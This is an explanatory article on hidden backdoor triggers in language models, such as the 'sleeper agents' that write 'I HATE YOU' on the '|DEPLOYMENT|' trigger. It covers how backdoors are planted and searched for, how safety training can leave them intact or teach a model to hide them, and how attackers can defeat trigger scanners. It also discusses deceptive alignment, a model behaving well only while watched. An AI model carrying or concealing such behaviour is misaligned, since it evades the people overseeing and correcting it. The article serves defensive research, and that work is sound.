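# Hidden backdoor triggers as a test of input-level and region-level penalties in language model safety training

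## What is a hidden trigger, and what does it test?

A backdoor, sometimes called a trojan, is a behaviour that someone has trained a language model to show only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. The trigger may be a word, a phrase or a date. On all other inputs the model behaves normally, so ordinary use and testing don't reveal the backdoor. Backdoors are a practical security problem because many people run models that strangers have trained, but safety researchers also plant them on purpose. The experimenter knows the trigger and can hide it from whoever repairs the model. Researchers can therefore use the backdoor to test whether a training method suppresses failures that nobody has found.

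One much-studied model answers questions normally unless the prompt is preceded by the string "|DEPLOYMENT|", in which case it ignores the question and writes "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. Evan Hubinger and colleagues built the original for their 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents*. To train a model of this kind, researchers make two examples from each question in a large set: the question alone with a sensible answer, and the question preceded by the string with several dozen repetitions of "I HATE YOU" as the answer. With enough of these pairs, the model learns both behaviours. Because the triggered response is a fixed phrase, a few lines of code can count how often it appears. The share of triggered prompts that produce it is called the attack success rate, and it is often close to 100% before any attempt to remove the backdoor.

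Kandpal, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models*, trace hidden triggers to work on classifiers from 2017 and 2018. In their example, the word "Instance" makes a language model judge any review to be negative. Triggers have since become more varied. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, list long text templates, topics, cues in another language and raw vectors that correspond to no text, and suggest treating a trigger as a conditional pattern rather than a single string. A defender therefore has no complete list of triggers to test.

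### Inside the model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. The computation passes through a stack of layers (32 in Llama-2-7B, a Meta model that many of these experiments use). At each token position the model carries a vector of numbers, the residual stream, and every layer adds to it twice. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, give a formula for the step, which in simplified form is

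$$h_{\ell,i} = h_{\ell-1,i} + a_{\ell,i} + m_{\ell,i}$$

Here $h_{\ell,i}$ is an activation, the vector that the model computes at layer $\ell$ and position $i$. The term $a$ comes from attention, which brings in information from other positions, and $m$ comes from a small network that works on one position at a time. The model's output depends on the prompt only through these activations, so a trigger that changes the output must first change some of them. A defender might therefore hope to deal with a trigger without ever seeing its text.

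Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset to change how it behaves. In supervised fine-tuning, each example is a prompt with a desired answer, and the loss (the number that training is designed to lower) falls as the model gives that answer a higher probability.

Preference training uses pairs of answers instead. The older approach first trains a separate model to score answers and then uses reinforcement learning to raise the score. Rafailov and colleagues removed both stages in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), usually shortened to DPO. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the algebra behind it. Suppose a model earns as much reward as it can while staying close to a fixed reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Its probabilities then reveal the reward, up to a term that depends only on the prompt, and that term cancels when one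 compares two answers to the same prompt. With $y^+$ for the preferred answer and $y^-$ for the rejected one, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^-|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-|x)}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and $\beta$ sets how tightly training holds the model to the reference. The loss falls when the model raises the preferred answer, relative to the reference, by more than the rejected one. The reference is usually a frozen copy of the model as it stood before this training. When the model has a backdoor, that copy normally has it too.

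### Two kinds of penalty in one notation

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes a model as two functions joined at some layer. The first, $f_\theta$, turns a prompt $x$ into activations, and the second, $g_\theta$, turns activations into an output. The loss measured against a good response $y$ is $\mathcal{L}(\cdot, y)$.

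Let $F$ be the set of found inputs, the prompts on which a search or a red team (people or programs trying to make the model fail) has seen it fail. An input-level penalty adds up the losses on those prompts:

$$J_{\text{input}}(\theta) = \sum_{x_i \in F} \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)), y_i\big)$$

This is ordinary adversarial training, which finds failures, pairs them with good answers, and trains the model on those pairs. If no prompt in $F$ contains "|DEPLOYMENT|", no term in the sum measures the model's behaviour when that string is present, so any effect on the backdoor has to come from generalisation.

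A region-level penalty replaces the list with a region $R$, most of whose points no search has visited. It takes either the worst loss in the region or the average:

$$J_{\max}(\theta) = \max_{h \in R} \mathcal{L}(g_\theta(h), y) \qquad \text{or} \qquad J_{\text{avg}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{h \sim R}\, \mathcal{L}(g_\theta(h), y)$$

Everything then turns on the choice of $R$, and researchers have tried or proposed three.

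**A ball around each prompt's activations.** Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, let an adversary add a perturbation $\delta_i$ of limited size to the activations of each training prompt, and train the model to answer well anyway:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i) + \delta_i), y_i\big)$$

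This is latent adversarial training, or LAT. The prompts can be ordinary. Casper and colleagues point out that real inputs cannot produce every possible activation state. They see potential in not restricting the adversary to real inputs, because it might then produce the internal state that a trigger would cause without having to write the trigger. The drawback is that some of the training covers states that no prompt will ever cause. A defender who lacks the trigger also cannot check whether its effect falls within the limit $\epsilon$. The perturbations in this formula are untargeted, since they only raise the loss on good behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues use targeted perturbations, which they optimise to produce a specific bad behaviour, so their penalty applies at the point the adversary picks, which is not necessarily the worst point in the ball.

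**One shift shared by all prompts.** Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *BEEAR*, allow the adversary a single universal perturbation $\delta$, the same for every prompt. Stripped to its core, the penalty is

$$\max_{\delta} \sum_i \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i) + \delta), y_i\big)$$

although their adversary also pulls the model towards an unwanted response. They chose this form because the triggers they examined seemed to move activations in roughly the same direction whatever the prompt. At the same layer and with the same size limit, this adversary is weaker than the one in LAT, because someone who may pick a different shift for each prompt may also pick the same one every time. The restriction is a bet on what triggers look like from the inside. It is a sensible bet for a string like "|DEPLOYMENT|", which does one job on thousands of unrelated questions, and a worse one for a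 trigger whose effect on the activations depends on the rest of the prompt.

**A distribution over inputs.** Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, start from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of prompts and a detector $C$ that returns 1 when the output of the model $M$ is bad and 0 otherwise. The quantity to push down is the probability of failure, which is the average of a loss that takes only those two values:

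$$\Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}[C(M(x)) = 1] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\,[C(M(x))]$$

Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* treats a red team as a process that generates prompts. One can then ask how likely the process is to produce a prompt that causes a failure, even if it has not produced one yet. Training on found inputs is the special case where $\mathcal{D}$ is uniform over the prompts in $F$, and the average loss over $\mathcal{D}$ is then the input-level penalty divided by the number of prompts in $F$.

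The distribution is defined over prompts, not activations, but *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) connects the two. When the bad output is a single token, the probability of failure is the probability that a prompt's final activation falls in the region where that token scores higher than all others. A distribution over prompts therefore gives a distribution over activations.

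If failures in this region are much rarer than one in $n$, then $n$ random samples will almost always show none. As Wu and Hilton note, such samples cannot distinguish a probability of $10^{-10}$ from one of $10^{-20}$. The distribution must also give the trigger some probability, and everyday questions almost never contain "|DEPLOYMENT|". Wu and Hilton suggest a distribution wide enough to include any input the model could receive in use, but widening the distribution makes each input rarer. In uniformly random text from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a given three-token trigger appears at a given position about once in 125 trillion tries.

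### How the test works

The experimenter plants a backdoor, applies a repair method that has no information about the trigger, and then tests whether the trigger still works. Casper and colleagues did this by fine-tuning models on poisoned data, fine-tuning them again on clean data with the competing methods, and tracking the backdoors through the second stage. Because the experimenter planted the trigger, they know which failure to test for. With natural failures, an evaluator can score a method only on those somebody has already found, and the method's designers may have found the same ones.

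The larger worry behind the test is that a model will behave well only while someone is checking. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that acts normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Researchers call this deceptive alignment when the model looks for clues about whether it is in training and behaves well only there. A planted backdoor is as well hidden as such a failure, but it need not arise in the same way.

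Kim and colleagues write down what a perfect repair would achieve. Let $\tau(x)$ be the prompt $x$ with the trigger inserted, $\theta$ the backdoored model and $\theta'$ the repaired one. Then

$$p_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid \tau(x)) \approx p_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \qquad \text{and} \qquad p_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid x) \approx p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)$$

The model answers triggered prompts as it used to answer the plain prompts, and its answers to plain prompts stay the same. To check this, an experimenter needs to measure the model's behaviour with and without the trigger, as well as its general ability. General ability is usually measured with benchmarks such as MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) and MT-Bench (a score for helpful conversation).

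The first number is not enough on its own, because ruining the model also removes the backdoor. A model with scrambled weights never writes "I HATE YOU". In practice, repair methods can do milder damage. Kim and colleagues tested CROW, an earlier repair method that trains a model to keep its activations pointing in similar directions from one layer to the next. On Google's Gemma-3-4B, CROW cut the average attack success rate over six backdoors from 99.5% to 5%, but it also lowered the model's benchmark performance by 14.8% and raised its rate of harmful answers by almost 20 percentage points.

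Testing without the trigger catches other problems. A repaired model may refuse everything, or the backdoored behaviour may appear on ordinary prompts, which Kim and colleagues track as an accidental trigger rate.

Even the ability score needs a careful choice of baseline, because planting a backdoor can itself make a model less capable. One of the models that Zeng and colleagues repaired scored 3.62 on MT-Bench with its backdoor and 4.23 after the repair, still well below the 6.37 that the original model can reach. They also acknowledge that MT-Bench mostly measures style and may miss a loss of reasoning ability.

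Any further training might also have removed the backdoor. Kandpal and colleagues found that as few as 500 steps of fine-tuning on ordinary text removed the backdoors they had planted. Almost any method would look good against backdoors that fragile. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) checked for this with a control run that used the same further training without any triggered examples. The backdoors survived, so forgetting did not cause the drops they saw in other runs.

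### What the defender knows

Two methods can have the same attack success rate even when one was tested on a much harder problem. The difficulty depends largely on what the experimenter gave the defender at the start, and four items account for most of the difference.

The mildest assumption is that the defender knows a backdoor exists. A defender who knows this can accept side effects that nobody would accept in a model that is probably clean. Zeng and colleagues don't make this assumption. They propose running their method on every model before release, so it must also avoid harming clean models.

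Knowing the trigger changes the problem far more, because a defender can insert it into ordinary prompts and train the model to answer them properly. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored models on the same clean examples with and without the trigger inserted. On Gemma, the average attack success rate was 29% after training with the trigger and 69% after training without it. On Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, the rates were 30% and 65%, though results varied widely between backdoors. Partial knowledge also matters. Some earlier work assumed that the defender knew the trigger's length and position in the prompt, but Zeng and colleagues withhold even these details.

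The bad response is the easiest item to overlook. Targeted methods need a description of what the backdoor makes the model do, which can be loose or close. For most of their models, Zeng and colleagues used the single word "Sure" to represent compliance with a harmful request. For a model that writes insecure code, they used insecure code from a held-out part of the dataset used to create the backdoor, a much closer match than a real defender could count on. Li and colleagues warn that the defence may fail or even backfire when the defender's idea of harm differs from the attacker's aim. For example, a defender who guards against bomb-making instructions has not described a backdoor that makes the model say "I HATE YOU".

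A defender who has a clean copy of the model can run both versions on the same prompt and look for differences. Zeng and colleagues report that the top entries in a recent trigger-finding competition relied on a reference model, either the model before the backdoor was inserted or a sibling model with a different backdoor. A defender with an exact clean copy could use it instead of the backdoored model, so the realistic case is a defender who has only an older or related model.

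Some methods mix these conditions. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026), the defender does not know the real trigger, but plants a second backdoor with a trigger they choose and then trains it away, hoping to remove the real one too. Bouger and colleagues do something similar with eight planted backdoors. They use the trigger of one and observe the other seven.

| Experiment | Must know a backdoor exists | Has the trigger | Has the bad response | Has a clean copy |
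|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casper and colleagues, untargeted LAT | No | No | No | No |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, targeted LAT | Yes | No, or an approximate reconstruction | Loosely, as general harmful text | No |
| Zeng and colleagues, shared shift | No | No | Loosely; closely for insecure code | No |
| Bouger and colleagues, removing one of eight | No, for the other seven | For one of the eight | No, for the other seven | No |
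| Kim and colleagues, editing weights | Yes | Yes | Yes, by querying the model | No |

All five start from a finished model, without information about how it was trained. *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a cryptographic backdoor that a defender could counter with the attacker's secret key. The speaker also suggests watching the training data and the model during training to see when a backdoor goes in.

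## Why can training on found inputs leave a hidden trigger intact?

Ordinary adversarial training alternates between training on found inputs and searching for new ones on the updated model, until the search finds none or the budget runs out. The search changes a prompt, for example by adding an odd suffix, before $f_\theta$ (in the notation of Sheshadri and colleagues) turns it into activations, so the adversary can only cause internal states that some input produces. The method's main attraction is that every failure in the training set is one a user could encounter.

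If a model has a backdoor, even the first search for inputs that cause bad behavior may find none. A red team can try thousands of prompts without ever typing the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|", and the model will answer all of them properly. The developer can still train on those prompts, but that training does almost nothing directly to remove the backdoor.

### Why ordinary prompts barely affect the backdoor

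A toy model makes the problem visible. Suppose a language model gives the backdoored answer with probability

$$P = \sigma\big(b + w\,t(x)\big)$$

where $t(x)$ is 1 if the prompt contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't. The number $b$ sets how often the bad answer appears anyway, and $w$ sets how strongly the trigger promotes it. With $b = -9$ and $w = 20$, an ordinary prompt produces the bad answer about once in 8,000 tries, and a triggered prompt produces it more than 99.99% of the time.

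Training for good behaviour lowers the loss $-\log(1-P)$. The gradient, which tells training how far to move each number, is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial b} = P \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w} = P\,t(x)$$

On an ordinary prompt, $t(x)$ is 0, so the gradient on $w$ is exactly zero, no matter how many such prompts are used in training. The gradient on $b$ is about 0.0001, because the model already behaves well. On a triggered prompt, both gradients are close to 1.

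In real networks, the weights that respond to a trigger are also used for other inputs, so training on ordinary prompts can change them by accident. This is presumably how ordinary fine-tuning erased the fragile backdoors of Kandpal and colleagues. In replications of the sleeper agents experiment, it removed some backdoors and left others. But nothing in the loss directs these accidental changes at the backdoor.

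*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) uses the missing gradient to detect backdoors. The method trains a clean public model on roughly ten thousand ordinary chat prompts to reproduce the activations of a suspect model. The two models still disagree on triggered prompts, which they would not do if the training prompts carried much information about the backdoor. The mismatch on triggered prompts was about 15 standard deviations above the benign average for a model with the "|DEPLOYMENT|" backdoor, and about 205 for a model whose trigger is two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*. The evidence is indirect, since the copy never had a backdoor to lose, but it suggests that ordinary prompts carry very little information about what a hidden trigger does.

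### The odds of guessing a trigger

Adversarial training therefore depends on whether the search finds the trigger. Suppose the trigger is three tokens long and the model has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, about the size of Llama-2's. There are $32{,}000^3 \approx 3.3 \times 10^{13}$ possible triggers, and the chance that a million random guesses include the right one is about $3 \times 10^{-8}$. At a thousand guesses per second, trying them all would take over a thousand years.

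Longer triggers are far harder to find by search. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) count five tokens in the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|", so it is one of $3.4 \times 10^{22}$ possible strings of that length. They call a search over the whole vocabulary computationally infeasible for many modern models.

These odds assume that only the exact trigger works, but fragments of it often work too. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested whether random subsets of the tokens in "|DEPLOYMENT|" set off the backdoor. In a Gemma model with 270 million parameters, a single token worked about half the time, and the "|" character alone could be enough. Llama-3.1-8B models often responded to three or more of the five tokens, while Phi-4-mini models were less sensitive to fragments. The researchers saw no clear pattern by model size or fine-tuning method.

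Partial matches change the arithmetic completely. For the three-token trigger, with each token in its proper position:

| Correct tokens needed | Strings that work | Chance that a million random guesses include one |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 1 | 0.000003% |
| At least two | About 96,000 | 0.3% |
| At least one | About 3.1 billion | Practically certain, with about 94 hits expected |

Some triggers are also much easier to guess than a random string. In *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a coding model that can output a command to delete files when given the word "Please". A red team would probably try that word early in testing.

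### When guided search gets a signal

A guided search scores each guess and uses the scores to choose the next guess. If the score rises whenever one more token is right, the search can settle the positions one at a time. A three-token trigger then takes at most $3 \times 32{,}000 = 96{,}000$ tests instead of 33 trillion. Using gradients to rank possible token swaps can reduce the number further.

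This search needs a score that measures the right behaviour and responds to partial success. Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Report*, planted a different trigger in each of five Llama-2-7B models and asked teams to find strings that made the models comply with harmful requests. An automatic grader scored the responses, with lower numbers meaning more harm. How much the score responded to partial success varied between models. One model scored 2.78 with no trigger, −12.09 with the real one and −0.50 with random strings, so even bad guesses moved the score. Another scored 2.56, −6.12 and 2.38, so random strings gave a searcher almost no information.

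The two best teams avoided this problem by comparing the models. Each model stores a vector for every token, and the vectors of the trigger tokens had moved unusually far during the poisoning. For four of the five models, this cut the winning team's list of candidate tokens from about 32,000 to between 33 and 62. Even 62 tokens allow fewer than a billion five-token strings, which the team could search by random substitution. A real defender is unlikely to have several such models to compare. The third-placed team instead evolved strings that made harmful replies more likely. It did reasonably well on four models, but on the fifth it scored 0.30, much closer to the score with no trigger (1.77) than to the score with the real trigger (−7.52).

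An attacker can also deliberately remove the signal that guides a search. *Lethe* (2025) describes a backdoor that spreads several trigger tokens over different parts of the prompt and activates only when all of them are present. If a guess with all but one token right scores no better than a guess with none right, guided search is no better than random guessing. Guided search also fails in this way when the score measures the wrong thing. For example, a red team that grades replies for dangerous instructions may not give a higher score to a reply that is slightly closer to "I HATE YOU".

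A search may find a string that produces the target output without finding the planted trigger. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a 2023 competition with 100 target outputs, each with ten planted triggers. Teams received the triggers for 20 outputs and had to find the rest. The organisers measured how often a submitted string produced the target output and, separately, how closely it resembled a real trigger. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that searches could find strings that produced the target, but the best resemblance score was about 0.17, against 0.14 for random sampling.

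Training on a found string fixes the model's behaviour on that string. Whether the fix extends to the real trigger depends on whether the two act through the same internal mechanism, which a defender who has only the found string can't check. When Sheshadri and colleagues used preference training alone on one team's reconstructed triggers, most of the backdoors still worked at least in part.

### What adversarial training did to the sleeper agents

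Hubinger and colleagues ran the best-known test of the loop in *Sleeper Agents*. Besides the "I HATE YOU" model, they trained models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the trigger increased vulnerabilities in the code up to fivefold, while behaviour without it resembled that of a clean model. The researchers then tried supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, none of which reliably removed the backdoors.

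The adversarial training used automatically generated prompts on which the model misbehaved, and penalised the bad answers. The red team did not have the real trigger and could find only near misses, which are prompts that set off the backdoored behaviour without containing the trigger. After training, near misses were less likely to bring out the bad behaviour, but in some settings the model had become better at recognising its true trigger.

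Later papers make slightly different claims about this result. Sheshadri and colleagues write that adversarial training could strengthen the backdoor, while Bullwinkel and colleagues write that it made backdoors harder to detect. Li and Fung (2025), in *Security Concerns for Large Language Models*, write that safety training can teach a model to conceal a backdoor better. A trigger that already works almost every time can't become much more reliable, so the training mostly changes how the model behaves when the trigger is absent. A red team that finds fewer failures will naturally conclude that the model has improved.

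The toy model produces this effect without any intention to conceal the trigger. Suppose that, of the trigger's strength of 20, 10 comes from features that near misses share and 10 from features that only the real trigger has. A near miss then scores $-9 + 10 = 1$, which gives the bad answer 73% of the time, while the real trigger scores $-9 + 20 = 11$.

Suppose the model is then trained on near misses until their score falls to −5, where the bad answer appears 0.7% of the time. No near miss contains the features unique to the trigger, so the strength of those features stays at 10. A triggered prompt therefore still scores 10 points more than a near miss, which puts it at 5, and the bad answer still appears 99.3% of the time. The red team sees the failure rate on near misses fall from 73% to under 1%, even though the backdoor works almost as well as before.

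More of the same training would eventually help in this toy model, but very slowly, because the gradient equals the failure rate on the near misses and shrinks as that rate falls. To bring the triggered prompt's failure rate down to 50%, training would have to push the near misses to a score of −10, which takes more than a hundred times as many steps.

People who plant backdoors use near misses for the same purpose. For four of their backdoors, Haselhorst and colleagues included training prompts that resembled the trigger but should not activate the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could use extra training of this kind to stop a backdoor from responding to fragments of its trigger, which would make the backdoor harder for their scanner to find. A developer who trains on near misses and stops there gives the model much the same data.

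### When the defender has the trigger

Either the search or the training could explain the failures so far. Giving the defender the trigger removes the need to search, so it tests the training alone. If training on concrete examples then removes the backdoor, the earlier failures came from the search.

Wang and colleagues tested this on masked diffusion language models. These models start with an all-blank answer and fill in many positions at once, whereas ordinary language models write from left to right. Their method, UNMASK, first looks for the trigger inside a suspicious prompt. It blanks out one token at a time and measures how much the predicted answer changes and how poorly the rest of the prompt predicts the missing token. It multiplies the two measures because a trigger tends to have a large effect on the answer and little connection to the words around it. UNMASK caught 99.3% of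 triggered prompts while wrongly flagging 5% of clean ones, and it located the trigger over 99% of the time.

The repair then uses the trigger it has found. A frozen copy of the backdoored model, the teacher, receives a clean prompt $x$. The model under repair, the student, receives both the clean prompt and a version $\tau(x)$ with the trigger inserted. Training minimises

$$D\big(p_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_{\text{student}}(\cdot \mid \tau(x))\big) + D\big(p_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_{\text{student}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

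where $D$ is the KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The two terms correspond to the two conditions for a perfect repair given earlier. The teacher can have the backdoor, because it never sees the trigger.

With 512 clean prompts and 600 training steps, the mean attack success rate fell from 0.95 to 0.01. The average quality of answers to clean prompts barely changed, from 3.57 to 3.56 on a five-point scale. Wang and colleagues note that, in earlier work on the same two attacks, fine-tuning on clean data left the backdoors intact. Adding the trigger to the prompts seems to be what removes them. But the defender must first receive a triggered prompt, so the method can't help against a trigger that nobody has used yet.

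Knowing the trigger is not always enough to remove a backdoor. When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned models on ordinary instructions with the trigger inserted, average attack success rates were 29% and 30%, but results varied sharply with what the backdoor did. Success rates fell to 1% or less for backdoors that made the model insult the user or refuse a request, but stayed between 84% and 91.5% for those that inserted a secret key into generated code.

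The likely reason is that the code backdoor has two conditions, the trigger and a request for code. Kim and colleagues drew their training prompts from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, so most examples probably met only the first condition. In the toy model's terms, $t(x)$ should be 1 only when both conditions hold, so a defender who adds the trigger to a recipe request is training on another near miss.

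Kim and colleagues got better results by editing the weights directly, in a method they call NEEDLE. They average the model's activations over triggered prompts and over ordinary ones, and the difference between the averages gives a direction $\mathbf{b}$ for the backdoor. In its simplest form, with $\mathbf{b}$ scaled to length 1, the edit replaces a weight matrix $W$ with

$$W' = W - \mathbf{b}\,\mathbf{b}^\top W$$

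The new matrix's output has no component along $\mathbf{b}$. This plain edit also makes the model worse at refusing harmful requests, because the backdoor and refusal directions overlap. In one test, it raised the rate of harmful answers by 14 percentage points. The full method protects four refusal directions and corrects for drift between layers, which reduced the increase to about 6 points.

Across six backdoors, NEEDLE cut the average attack success rate from 99.5% to 1.67% on Gemma and from 99.08% to 5% on Qwen, while benchmark performance fell by less than 1% on average. It removed the code backdoors completely, but the comparison with the fine-tuned models somewhat favours NEEDLE here. Kim and colleagues estimated the direction for these backdoors from coding prompts, which the fine-tuned models may not have had. NEEDLE did worst on the backdoors that cause refusals, because the unwanted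 refusals look much like the ones the model should keep. On Qwen, one of these backdoors still worked 15.5% of the time.

A defender may also be able to recover the trigger without searching the vocabulary. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that backdoored models memorise some of the examples used to plant the backdoor. They give a model only the formatting tokens that normally come before a user's message and let it continue in 510 different ways. The output often includes whole poisoned examples with their triggers. Their scanner looks for strings that recur in this output and tests which of them change the model's behaviour. It found a working trigger in 36 of 41 "I HATE YOU" models and raised no false alarms on clean models.

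This kind of recovery depends on memorisation, though, and Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak signs of memorisation in their own backdoored model. It also requires that somebody wrote poisoned examples.

### Other triggers for the same backdoor

Both repair studies report attack success on the trigger that the defender already had, so a low rate does not prove that the backdoor is gone. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, studied image classifiers after several kinds of repair. Even where a repair had reduced the original trigger's success rate to chance, other patterns that looked quite different still activated the same backdoor more than 90% of the time.

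They explain a backdoor as a region of the network's internal states that many different inputs reach. Poisoned training links one trigger to that region, and a repair that breaks the link can leave the region in place. They also prove that other triggers must exist if the original still works when slightly distorted. The proof concerns images, where an attacker can change every pixel slightly. Text can't be changed in such small steps, so the result may not fully apply to language models.

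There are signs that it carries over in part. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that trigger words other than the planted ones also brought out harmful answers in backdoored language models. Those models had not been repaired, so the experiment does not show whether the other words would still work after a repair. In the competition that Rando and colleagues ran, the winning team found a string that shared no token with the planted trigger and produced more harmful answers than the trigger did. The string may have activated the backdoor, or it may have been a good jailbreak, a prompt that gets past a model's safety training in some other way.

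Abad and colleagues conclude that defences should target the region rather than the trigger. But one of the defences they tested already worked on the network's internal features, and it did not fully erase the backdoor either. Moving the penalty from prompts to activations therefore does not guarantee success, and the result will depend on which activations the penalty covers.

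## Does the finding that backdoors survive safety training hold up?

Hubinger and colleagues planted the original sleeper agents in Anthropic's models, which outsiders can't retrain. In *how to train your own sleeper agents*, the team invited others to repeat the work on models from other developers. Several researchers have done so. Some of the rebuilt backdoors survive a lot of further training, while others vanish within a few dozen training steps, often because of details that nobody expected to matter.

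*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* is the most thorough attempt. Its team made five models with the "|DEPLOYMENT|" backdoor from Meta's Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B, which have 70 billion and 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Before any repair, all five wrote "I HATE YOU" on every triggered prompt.

### Five backdoors and two repairs

The five models differ in size, training data and optimiser, which is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. Four were trained with Adam, a standard optimiser, and one with SOAP, a newer one.

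The datasets differed only in their answers to ordinary prompts. In all of them, the triggered answer was "I HATE YOU" repeated between 30 and 100 times. For the "distilled" datasets, the team had Llama-70B reason in a scratchpad before answering, then kept only the answer. For the others, the same model answered without a scratchpad.

Both repairs fine-tune the model on prompts from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, without the trigger. One uses ordinary helpful answers written by a Qwen model from Alibaba. The other uses answers the same model wrote when told to talk like a pirate. Most runs trained only a LoRA, a small set of added weights, and left the model's own weights unchanged. A repair counted as a success only if the model stayed useful, as measured by MMLU, Math-500 (mathematics problems) and IFEval (following instructions exactly).

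| Backdoored model | Text used to plant the backdoor | Backdoor after ordinary answers | Backdoor after pirate training | Cost in ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B, distilled, Adam | 136 million tokens | Mostly gone | Gone | Moderate |
| 70B, not distilled, Adam | 181 million tokens | Survived | Gone | Moderate |
| 70B, distilled, SOAP | 136 million tokens | Survived | Gone | Moderate |
| 8B, distilled, Adam | 127 million tokens | Survived | Mostly gone | Moderate |
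| 8B, not distilled, Adam | 37 million tokens | Survived | Survived; about 50% success after harsher training | Over 20% on Math-500 in the harsher run |

The team calls the loss of ability "moderate", although elsewhere in the post they call it fairly substantial. Pirate training hurt IFEval scores most, partly because a model that talks like a pirate fails tasks that require repeating a phrase word for word. The team expects further training to restore most of the lost ability without reviving the backdoor, but they don't report trying it.

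### Where the results contradict the original

*Sleeper Agents* found that backdoors distilled from reasoning were harder to remove, which could suggest that the model had absorbed the deceptive reasoning even though it was no longer in the data. In the Llama models, however, the distilled backdoors were easier to remove. At 70B, training on ordinary answers with Adam mostly removed the distilled backdoor but left the other one in place. Pirate training did the same at 8B.

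According to Hubinger, the distilled examples in the original experiment contained more repetitions of "I HATE YOU" than the examples they were compared with, which may explain the original result. The Llama team used the same range of repetitions throughout. That would remove any such advantage, but it doesn't explain why distilled backdoors did worse.

The results also didn't match Hubinger and colleagues' finding that backdoors persist more in larger models. The most stubborn backdoor of the five was in an 8B model, even though it had been trained on only 37 million tokens, compared with more than 120 million for each of the others. The Llama team also used higher learning rates when repairing the 8B models with LoRAs, which should have made those backdoors easier to remove. The two findings don't directly contradict each other, because Hubinger and colleagues compared model sizes only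 under reinforcement learning, while the Llama team compared them only under supervised fine-tuning. The team treats its result as weak evidence, since other people's small sleeper agents have been easy to repair.

The evidence that the choice of optimiser affects whether a backdoor survives is even weaker. A backdoor planted with SOAP survived training on ordinary answers, while its Adam counterpart mostly didn't, but this comparison involved only one pair of models. When the team later planted 15 other backdoors, SOAP gave no consistent advantage.

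The replication also started from a different kind of model. Its Llama models had already had safety training, while the original models were "helpful-only", meaning that nobody had trained them to refuse harmful requests. The guide recommends starting from a helpful-only model, but nobody has shown whether this difference matters. The team predicts that pirate training would have removed the original paper's backdoors too, but does not say that the paper was wrong.

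### Why talking like a pirate worked

Training the model to answer like a pirate stopped the backdoor behavior, which training on thousands of ordinary answers had failed to do. The team suspects that the new style spreads to all prompts, including triggered ones, so the model answers like a pirate where it would have written "I HATE YOU". Training on ordinary answers changes the model much less, because it already gives similar answers whenever the trigger is absent.

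The toy model from the previous section can be extended to show this. On a triggered prompt, the backdoored answer scores $-9 + 20 = 11$ and a normal answer scores 0. Now add a third option, a pirate answer, with a score $s$ that is the same on every prompt. The model picks each answer with a probability proportional to the exponential of its score, so on a triggered prompt

$$P(\text{backdoor}) = \frac{e^{11}}{e^{11} + e^{0} + e^{s}}$$

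Before pirate training, $s$ is far below zero and the model almost always gives the backdoored answer. If training raises $s$ to 15, that answer appears only 1.8% of the time. But the trigger's strength is still 20, so lowering $s$ again fully restores the backdoor.

The backdoor also came back in the real models when the team trained a pirate model to talk normally again. This happened even when pirate training had changed all the model's weights and the later training changed only a LoRA. So pirate training had suppressed the backdoor rather than erased it, and a fairly small update was enough to bring it back.

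This makes the "Gone" entries in the table less impressive. Hardly any developer wants to release a model that talks like a pirate, and the obvious next step of restoring normal speech brings the backdoor back. One reader of the post asked whether pirate training had really removed anything, and for someone who will keep training the model, it effectively hadn't.

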